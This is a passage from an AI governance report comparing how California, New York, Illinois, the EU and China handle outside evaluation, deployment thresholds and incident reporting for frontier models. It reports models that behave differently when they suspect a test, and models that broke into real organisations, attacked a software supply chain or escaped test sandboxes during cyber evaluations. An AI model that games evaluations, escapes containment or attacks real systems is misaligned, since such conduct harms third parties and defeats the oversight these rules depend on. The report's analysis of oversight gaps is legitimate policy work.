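Illinois kept its requirement. *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) reports that the bill passed the legislature with broad support. Michigan's pending bill has a similar requirement, but CSIS thinks legislators might still soften or remove it.

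The Illinois audit is limited because the auditor checks the company against a framework the company wrote itself, so a company that promises very little is easy to audit. Strict auditing could even discourage ambitious promises, since each one is another commitment the company might fail to meet. The law reduces this problem by requiring the framework to cover certain subjects, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it lets the company set those thresholds.

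In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which the Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks* describes as the country's first framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks. He also signed a law creating a registry of evaluators and asked a group of experts whether the state should require the most powerful AI companies to have evaluators on site, according to *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), a CalMatters news report published in Lost Coast Outpost. The two laws set standards for evaluators but left open whether developers should have to give them access.

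### California's proposal for evaluators inside companies

On December 7, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would revise SB 53. Large frontier developers would have to accept "embedded evaluators" assigned by the state (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). All frontier developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before internal use and before release.

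This differs from the Illinois audit in two ways. An auditor who comes once a year mostly sees records of decisions the company has already made, whereas an evaluator on site could learn of a worrying result while there is still time to respond. The state would also choose the evaluator, so a company couldn't pick a lenient one.

The duty to assess models before internal use addresses a gap in any system that requires tests only before public release. A developer may use its strongest model for months to write code and do research before releasing it. If the model sabotages that work or escapes the company's control during those months, a pre-release test would come too late to prevent the harm.

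AB 1 would also change who counts as a large developer. SB 53 uses annual revenue of more than $500 million, while AB 1 would use annual spending of more than $100 million on frontier AI research and development. A laboratory that spends that much would therefore face the strongest duties even if it had no revenue. According to *RTFB*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the bill's text, AB 1 would also lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, the same figure the EU uses.

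A bad result would have much more serious consequences than under current state law. California's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring the bill. Mowshowitz strongly endorses it, provided its technical problems are fixed, and reports support from individual employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though the companies may take a different view.

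The bill is days old, and Congress could block it. The bipartisan discussion draft of a federal AI law would override state laws on model development for three years, and Newsweek notes that this could conflict with some of California's proposed testing requirements.

### Should outsiders have to test?

Industry groups argued during the drafting of the EU's Code that mandatory outside evaluation went beyond what the AI Act requires. This is a fair reading of the law, since Article 55 allows developers to evaluate their models internally, but it doesn't show that internal testing is good enough.

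The practical objections are stronger. An outsider who can examine a model closely could leak trade secrets or help someone steal the weights. Evaluation takes time, and even a few weeks' delay can be expensive. Few people can do this work well, and there is no accepted standard for an adequate AI audit. If a law created demand for hundreds of audits before the expertise existed, companies might buy reassuring reports of little value.

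Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, replies that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". A developer chooses which tests to run, how hard to push the model and how to describe the results, and it loses money if the results delay a launch, so even honest staff may stop looking for problems a little early. An evaluator can also work on the company's own premises and computers without holding a copy of the weights, which partly answers the security objection.

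An outside evaluator still has a conflict of interest if the company can decide not to hire it again. Bauer-Kahan told CalMatters that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her account is second-hand, and she has a bill to promote, but the incentive it describes is easy to believe. That incentive is the best argument for having the state assign evaluators.

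Evaluators assigned by the state may come to see things as a company's managers do if they work inside it every day. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at nuclear plants, rotates them between sites partly for this reason. California could also rotate its evaluators if it can find enough of them.

Some of the industry's resistance to independent evaluation has faded. Lost Coast Outpost reports that AI agents attacked real websites during several tests in 2026, and that the chief executives of leading AI companies then committed to independent evaluations. In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking for standards for these evaluations. But under a voluntary commitment, the company still chooses the evaluator and decides what the evaluator may see.

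### How much can a test prove?

Evaluators have often had poor access to models. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025, it reported that it had relatively little time and used only simple software to let the model act as an agent. It expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. Access also varies between evaluators. CAISI often receives versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, while many outside researchers can test only the public version.

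More time wouldn't solve everything, because a clean result from a finite number of attempts can't rule out a rare failure. Suppose testers send a model 300 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. The highest true failure rate p that is still plausible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, satisfies

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05,

which gives a p of about 1 percent. If people then sent the model a million such requests, as many as 10,000 could succeed. Even this assumes that the test requests were a random sample of the real ones, but attackers search for whatever works. Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards despite the weeks of testing before its launch.

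Another difficulty is that newer models often suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The figure doesn't show that the model believed it was being tested, or that it behaved better as a result. But if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of how it will act elsewhere.

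A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10 percent chance that a model is unsafe. A safe model always passes their test, and an unsafe one that can't recognise the test passes 30 percent of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is unsafe falls from 10 percent to about 3 percent:

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.03.

Now suppose that an unsafe model suspects the test 96 percent of the time and always behaves well when it does. It then passes with a probability of 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.3, or about 97 percent. A pass lowers the chance that the model is unsafe only to 9.7 percent, so the evaluators learn almost nothing from it. This is close to the worst case, and real models probably fall between the two.

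In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the evaluation in simulation and found that the model's belief that the people were simulated would be a weak excuse. The model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets weren't real, and it frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

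The incident also exposed a trade-off between security and realism in test design. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. Afterwards it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they run, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October. The precautions were necessary, but a closed environment looks less like the real world, which may make it easier for a model to work out that it is being tested.

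A regulator should give much more weight to a failed test than to a passed one. A failure shows that the model will do something dangerous in at least some conditions, which can justify holding it back or adding safeguards. A pass is a reason to release the model gradually and keep monitoring it, especially if the developer chose the test.

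## Who decides that a model is too dangerous to release?

In most governance frameworks, the developer decides. It chooses the level of risk it considers unacceptable, judges whether its model has reached that level, and decides how to respond. Governments mostly require companies to write these decisions down, and some also require companies to follow what they wrote. New York's legislature went further in 2025 and banned the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of severe harm, but removed the ban before it took effect.

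### What companies promised in Seoul

Anthropic published a safety framework with deployment thresholds in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar ones. The idea spread to much of the industry in May 2024, when sixteen companies became the first to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Besides these three, the signatories included Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI.

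Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It explains how it chose them, gives examples of intolerable situations and monitors how close its models are to the thresholds. It promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't keep the risk below a threshold.

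The thresholds apply to the risk that remains after safeguards, so the company has to judge both the model's capabilities and how well its own filters work.

Companies are supposed to set their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but nobody has to approve the result. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the commitments almost the best possible short of every company adopting the same specific policy, but pointed out that they leave open where the thresholds should be and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Governments also agreed to work on thresholds. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed at the same summit to develop shared ones for severe risks.

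The commitments also let a company change its approach later, as long as it tells the public and gives its reasons.

### The EU Code's procedure

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a procedure for keeping a similar promise. It applies to signatories whose models carry systemic risk.

1. The company defines risk tiers for each systemic risk. It must base them on what a model can do and make them measurable, and at least one tier must be higher than its model has reached. It also describes the safeguards that it would need at each tier.
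2. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may express the estimate in numbers or in words such as "moderate".
3. It compares the results with its tiers, adds a safety margin, and determines whether the risk is acceptable.
4. If the risk is acceptable, the company may proceed. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The same applies if it can foresee that the risk will soon be unacceptable.
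5. Before release, it writes a report for the AI Office that justifies the decision and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

The safety margin allows for errors in the company's own assessment. Its testers may not have got the best performance out of the model, the model may improve after the test, or users may find a way around the filters. The company sets the size of the margin, which must be "appropriate" for the risk.

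A signatory has to use tiers for the systemic risks of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For other systemic risks, it can choose different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

A signatory to the Code must finalise its framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it. The office therefore has at least a week or so to read the framework before launch. Neither the framework nor the release needs the office's approval, but the AI Act itself lets the Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

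### California's duty to publish and comply

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, which makes the company's own promises enforceable (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe how the company defines thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

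The law doesn't limit how high a company may set its thresholds or require the company to promise ever to hold a model back, so the wording of the framework matters a great deal. One company might write that it "will not release" a model above a certain level without filters, and another that it "will consider additional safeguards" at the same level. If both released such a model without filters, only the first would have broken its framework, and the attorney general could seek a fine of up to $1 million.

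A company can also rewrite its framework. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, so the new version can apply for almost a month before anyone outside the company knows about it.

### A hypothetical model near the line

A made-up example shows how the three sets of rules would apply to the same release. Suppose a Californian company has trained a model large enough to meet every size threshold in the rules, sells it in Europe, and has signed both the Code and the Seoul commitments. The company's framework has a tier for biological weapons based on an uplift trial, in which people with basic scientific training use the model to plan the production of a pathogen and experts judge whether each plan is workable. If at least half the plans are workable, the model has reached the tier, and the company may release it only with strong filters and with access to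 advanced biology limited to approved laboratories.

In a trial with 100 people, 42 plans are workable. The 95 percent confidence interval is

0.42 ± 1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 / 100) ≈ 0.42 ± 0.10,

or about 32 to 52 percent. The company can't be confident that the true rate is below half.

Under the EU Code, the outcome depends on the company's safety margin. With a margin of ten percentage points, the company would act at 40 percent and treat the tier as reached. With a margin of five, it would act at 45 percent, and the same model would pass. Suppose the company chose ten, then installed the filters, limited access, repeated the assessment and concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable. Its report to the AI Office must include the evaluation results that bear on the risk and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can check some of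 its reasoning. The company makes the first decision, but officials could disagree and use the Commission's powers under the AI Act.

California doesn't require a margin. If the framework the company published there sets the line at half and includes no margin, the company can release the model without the extra safeguards, because 42 is less than 50. The company must publish a summary of its risk assessment by the day of release, and it may not knowingly mislead the public about the danger. The state doesn't receive the assessment in advance, though it does receive quarterly summaries of risks from internal use.

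The Seoul commitments would also leave the decision to the company. It would have promised not to release the model if it believed that its filters would fail and it had no better safeguard. The US government could advise it, but nobody could enforce the promise.

| Rule | Who sets the line | Who judges that a model has crossed it | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | The company, with outside input "as appropriate" | The company | The company |
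| EU Code and AI Act | The company, within the Code's requirements | The company first; the AI Office can run its own evaluation | The company or the Commission |
| California SB 53 | The company | The company; the attorney general can argue in court that it broke its own framework | The company; the act provides only for fines |
| New York's RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 (never in force) | The legislature | The company first, then a court | The company or a court |

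The US government used none of these rules when it forced two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026. The Commerce Department used export controls and decided for itself what counted as too dangerous.

### The bans that New York and California gave up

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from releasing any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human involvement. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction as well as a fine.

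In the made-up example, the attorney general could have argued that 42 workable plans out of 100 were too many, regardless of the company's framework. The company might have answered that its filters made the remaining risk reasonable, and a judge would have had to decide. The state would have had evidence, because the act also required developers to keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests.

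Governor Hochul signed the act on the condition that legislators amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments replaced the ban with duties to publish and report. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* calls the removal of the ban perhaps the most significant change. The amendments gave companies nearly uniform rules in New York and California, but they also removed the only standard in New York's law that didn't depend on what a company had promised.

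California had considered a similar ban a year earlier. SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have prohibited both release and most internal use of a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Because "unreasonable" is vague, a developer with a borderline model might not have known whether the ban applied. The bill partly addressed this by listing what a court should consider when judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including how well the developer had investigated the risks and how its safety protocol compared with those of companies with similar models. Courts use comparable tests in negligence cases, but usually after an injury, when they know more about what went wrong.

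Before training a model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down under the bill. This requirement would have covered the training run, the model and every modified version under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer would have written its own conditions for a shutdown, and the bill's requirement would not have given officials a way to shut the model down themselves.

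The shutdown duty was still in SB 1047 when Newsom vetoed the bill. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) questioned whether a rule should depend on a model's cost and computation or on the system's actual risks. The bill's ban on unreasonable risk did depend on actual risks, but only for models that had first crossed its compute and cost thresholds. SB 53 restored neither the ban nor the shutdown duty.

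### Grades and red lines in China

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely severe. The grade depends on where people use a system, how capable the system is and how widely it has spread. The levels give officials and companies a common vocabulary, but the framework is soft law, so even the highest grade doesn't oblige a developer to withhold a model.

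The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework has something closer to a deployment threshold. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also develops models, wrote it with Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing. The first version, from July 2025, sets a yellow line and a red line for each risk. A developer can release a model below the yellow line with routine monitoring. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards and controlled access. If a model is above the red line, the developer should suspend its development or deployment. The hypothetical model would probably fall between the two lines.

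The laboratory's researchers tested leading models that month and found that none had crossed a red line, but they couldn't rule out that most were already in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. The framework doesn't bind other Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Most of these rules rely on thresholds that companies set for themselves, so it matters whether companies keep to them. The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic, whose original Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic removed that commitment on February 24, 2026.

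Until then, the policy had worked at least once. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, including filters on users' requests and the model's answers. It took this precaution even though it couldn't establish that its model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) reports that these safeguards were feasible at a reasonable cost.

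Anthropic expected the next levels to be much harder because they would have required protection against the most capable state hackers. It cites a study by the research organisation RAND that describes the highest standard of security as "currently not possible". Anthropic also found that its thresholds were less clear than it had hoped. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but ambiguous results persuaded hardly anyone.

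Anthropic's main argument, in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to follow the industry recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

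This argument is reasonable up to a point. A pause by one company might achieve little, and a promise that nobody expects the company to keep is worse than an honest plan. But any competitor can reason the same way, and then no company pauses. OpenAI had added a milder version of the idea to its framework in April 2025, reserving the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It had kept its commitment while the safeguards were manageable, but withdrew it before reaching the levels at which keeping it might have become very burdensome.

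Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders saw the change as a broken promise and that some concluded no company's safety commitments were worth anything. In November, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, cited the change when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by November 24.

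The legal consequences were slight. Anthropic had signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to deploy a model whose risks it couldn't control, but they also allow a company to revise its approach if it explains why. California's SB 53, which was already in force, penalises a company for breaking its framework but not for openly weakening it. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance document for the legal requirements, so California can't necessarily enforce a promise in the company's main policy. The EU Code, which Anthropic has signed, is a stronger constraint because it still commits the company to proceed only if it has determined that a model's systemic risks are acceptable.

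### What happened when Anthropic met a threshold

One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it sees or expects a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. Dramatic acceleration means twice the previous rate, with automated research as a plausible major cause. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms three times as efficient, so effective scale grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

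On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold. It based the judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Five days earlier, METR had published an assessment based partly on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

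Anthropic deserves some credit for declaring the threshold met before the evidence was conclusive, but its policy doesn't require a pause at that point. Its own plan calls for ambitious security research, thorough logging and analysis of its AI development, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and risk reports that at least one independent expert reviews. Anthropic recommends a far stricter standard for the industry, but doesn't commit to meeting it alone. Under that standard, a developer at this threshold should be able to argue strongly that even hackers backed by leading states couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that even its own chief executive couldn't misuse them.

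### METR's second opinion

Anthropic's risk reports are now the main place where it argues that its models are safe enough. In October 2026, METR reviewed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

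That is a weak basis for releasing the next model, which will be more capable. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

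The EU Code helps here by requiring signatories to describe the conditions under which their case for safety would no longer hold. For Anthropic, an increase in capability would be an obvious condition.

### Trust but verify

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and SB 53 follows it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the fullest case for this approach. It argues that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but that serious harm may come first if they wait for better evidence. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. Companies hold much of the technical knowledge, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose the results, while public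 bodies check their claims.

The case has become more urgent since the law passed, because risks that were hypothetical in 2025 now have documented examples, such as models that found and exploited unknown software flaws. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues don't think SB 53 is sufficient. They want California to build its capacity for evaluation, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also consider it an open question for the state how detailed company frameworks should be. Officials can verify little in a framework that lacks detail. After doing this work, some of the contributors moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives incident reports.

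One objection is that the regulated company writes the standard by which the state will judge it, and can revise that standard when it becomes inconvenient. The reply is that nobody else could have written better thresholds in 2025. Anthropic's trouble with biological tests gives this reply some support, because even with the model in its own laboratory, the company couldn't tell whether the model had crossed the threshold.

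But this argument supports letting companies propose the threshold more than it supports letting them judge whether they have crossed it. When the evidence is ambiguous, the decision depends on how much doubt whoever makes it will tolerate, and a company that loses money by waiting is likely to tolerate more than the public would. SB 53 does little to correct for this, because California can check whether a company followed its framework, but the act gives officials no power to test the model themselves or to reject a threshold as too high. METR's review came closer to verification than anything the act requires, and METR could do it only because Anthropic gave it access.

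Anthropic itself recommends that third parties decide which developers must justify the safety of their models and whether their arguments are adequate. That would need a new law and many more qualified reviewers. California could make a smaller change much sooner by requiring companies to announce a weaker threshold before it takes effect, instead of up to 30 days afterwards. The attorney general still couldn't forbid the change, but employees, customers and legislators would have time to object before the company released a model under the weaker threshold.

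## What must be reported after an incident, to whom and how fast?

The EU and California already require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to a public authority, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. Their deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days, but their definitions of an incident differ far more. In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests, and it is doubtful whether any binding law required the company to report the break-ins.

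### The four parts of a reporting duty

Schwab and colleagues divide a reporting duty into four parts: a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. They argue that nobody can enforce the duty in practice if any part is missing. For example, if a law only requires companies to report "promptly", it sets no date after which a company is clearly late.

According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), only the EU and California had mandatory incident reporting specific to AI in May 2026. Several of the rules below are not yet in force or were not written for AI.

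| Rule | Recipient | Trigger | Deadline | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (models with systemic risk) | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Fines, since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | Fines |
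| EU Code of Practice | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Serious incident, with a separate deadline for cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | None of its own |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services; a law enforcement or public safety authority if danger is imminent | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger of death or serious injury | Up to $1 million, for large developers only |
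| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Department of Financial Services | Same as California | 72 hours, or 24 for imminent danger | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | State emergency management agency | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 if a life is in imminent danger | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| South Korea's draft notification, for models above the compute threshold | Not final | Not final | Not final | Not final |
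| China's cybersecurity incident measures | Provincial internet regulator; sector regulator and police for critical infrastructure | Serious harm to networks, systems or data | 4 hours, or 1 for critical infrastructure | Penalties under cybersecurity law |

Article 55 of the AI Act requires reporting without undue delay but sets no fixed deadline, so the Code of Practice sets deadlines for its signatories. They have 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for a violation of fundamental rights or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and how the company is responding. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks, and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days of resolving the incident.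 Missing a deadline isn't automatically a breach of the Act, but it would make it harder for the company to argue that it had reported without undue delay.

Article 73 uses a similar scale for high-risk systems such as recruitment tools. Under the European Commission's consolidated text, a provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect an inquiry into the causes. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date. The Digital Omnibus has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so Article 73 will probably matter little before December 2027.

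California requires much less detail. A report there must give the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. New York's law is stricter about when the reporting period starts. Gluck notes that the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company can't delay the deadline by prolonging its internal investigation.

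### What counts as an incident?

The EU defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

California's law has a narrower and stranger list. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote its four kinds of critical safety incident:

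1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage) causes actual harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

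New York's amended law uses the same definition.

The two approaches treat ordinary cases differently. Suppose a chatbot encourages a suicidal user, who then dies. Under the Code, the developer must report the death within ten days of suspecting a link. California would not require a report, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it and one death is far below the catastrophic threshold. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the Code requires a report within five days, while California requires none.

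But California's list is wider in one respect. If a model secretly disabled its developer's monitoring and the developer caught it before anyone was harmed, the fourth category could still require a report. The AI Act's definition requires harm, so in the EU this would probably be a near miss.

### How far do China's rules reach?

China's main reporting rules cover cybersecurity. Measures from the Cyberspace Administration of China, in force since November 1, 2025, apply to companies and institutions that run networks or provide services over them. They cover events that harm networks, information systems or data, whether the cause is an attack, a software fault or human error. Operators must report only the more serious events, such as a leak of personal data about more than a million people.

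These measures cover an AI failure only if it damages a network. A power company could have one hour to report that a faulty AI agent had brought down its control system. The measures wouldn't apply if a chatbot gave someone working instructions for a nerve agent, because no network would have been damaged.

The 2023 rules on generative AI partly fill this gap. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and tell the authorities, but the rules set no deadline in hours or days. A model that deceived its developer or resisted shutdown would not clearly fall under either set of rules unless it also damaged a network or produced illegal content.

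### Claude's break-ins during cybersecurity tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into fictional companies. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Three models got into the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, a model obtained login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published malicious code that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case by September 9.

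Anthropic began reviewing its test records on July 23 and had identified the first three cases by July 24. It began notifying the affected organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. Counting from July 24, the rules would have worked as follows:

| Rule | Last day to report | Did Anthropic have to report? |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice, which Anthropic has signed | July 29 | Probably, if the break-ins were serious and affected the EU |
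| AI Act, Article 55 | No fixed date | Only if the harm to property or rights was serious enough |
| California SB 53 | August 8 | Almost certainly not |
| RAISE and Illinois SB 315 | July 27 | No, since neither was in force |

The incident fits none of California's four categories of reportable incident. Nobody stole the models' weights, Anthropic describes no injuries, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining category is deception, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. If the models had attempted it, the exemption for evaluations might not have protected the company, because a hacking test isn't designed to make a model deceive its own developer.

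The EU rules are less clear. The Code's five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, which seems to describe these cases well. But the Code takes its definition of a serious incident from the AI Act, which doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. Anthropic could argue that a break-in counts only if it also causes one of the harms the Act lists. The Commission could reply that stolen credentials and exposed data are serious harm to property, or a breach of data protection rights.

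It is also unclear whether all three models count. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market, and one of the three was an internal research model, but the Code covers incidents across a model's entire lifecycle. Anthropic also didn't say where the affected organisations were.

Anthropic's July account doesn't mention a report to any authority. That doesn't show that Anthropic filed none, because the Act keeps what companies submit under Article 55 confidential. The AI Office's power to penalise developers began only on August 2, so the company risked little by reporting late. A cautious company would probably have filed a report anyway. The Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

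All these deadlines run from the day a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that doesn't search its records may never have anything to report. The earliest break-ins happened in April, but Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident on July 21. The first two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. The Code partly addresses this weakness by requiring signatories to keep track of incidents and check sources such as police reports, the press and social media.

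### Nineteen actions, or one incident?

OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. This was a clear loss of control in the ordinary sense, but under SB 53 loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the escape only if it met the law's test for deception, and it is debatable whether exploiting a software flaw is a "deceptive technique".

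The UK's AISI found similar behaviour in its own tests on July 28. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It adds that these were not 19 separate incidents, since most came from one sustained effort by a single agent. A regulator could therefore record one incident, ten or nineteen. Nobody has settled when one incident ends and the next begins, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem for the whole field. The Code allows companies to put several similar incidents in one report, which saves paperwork but makes the number of reports a poor measure of how often models misbehave.

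AISI found that no real-world harm resulted. In the worst case, the supply-chain attack by Mythos 5 described earlier, a human maintainer rejected the malicious code. This looks like a near miss under the Code's definition. AISI published the case voluntarily and warned that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier as a backup.

### What the Commission asked

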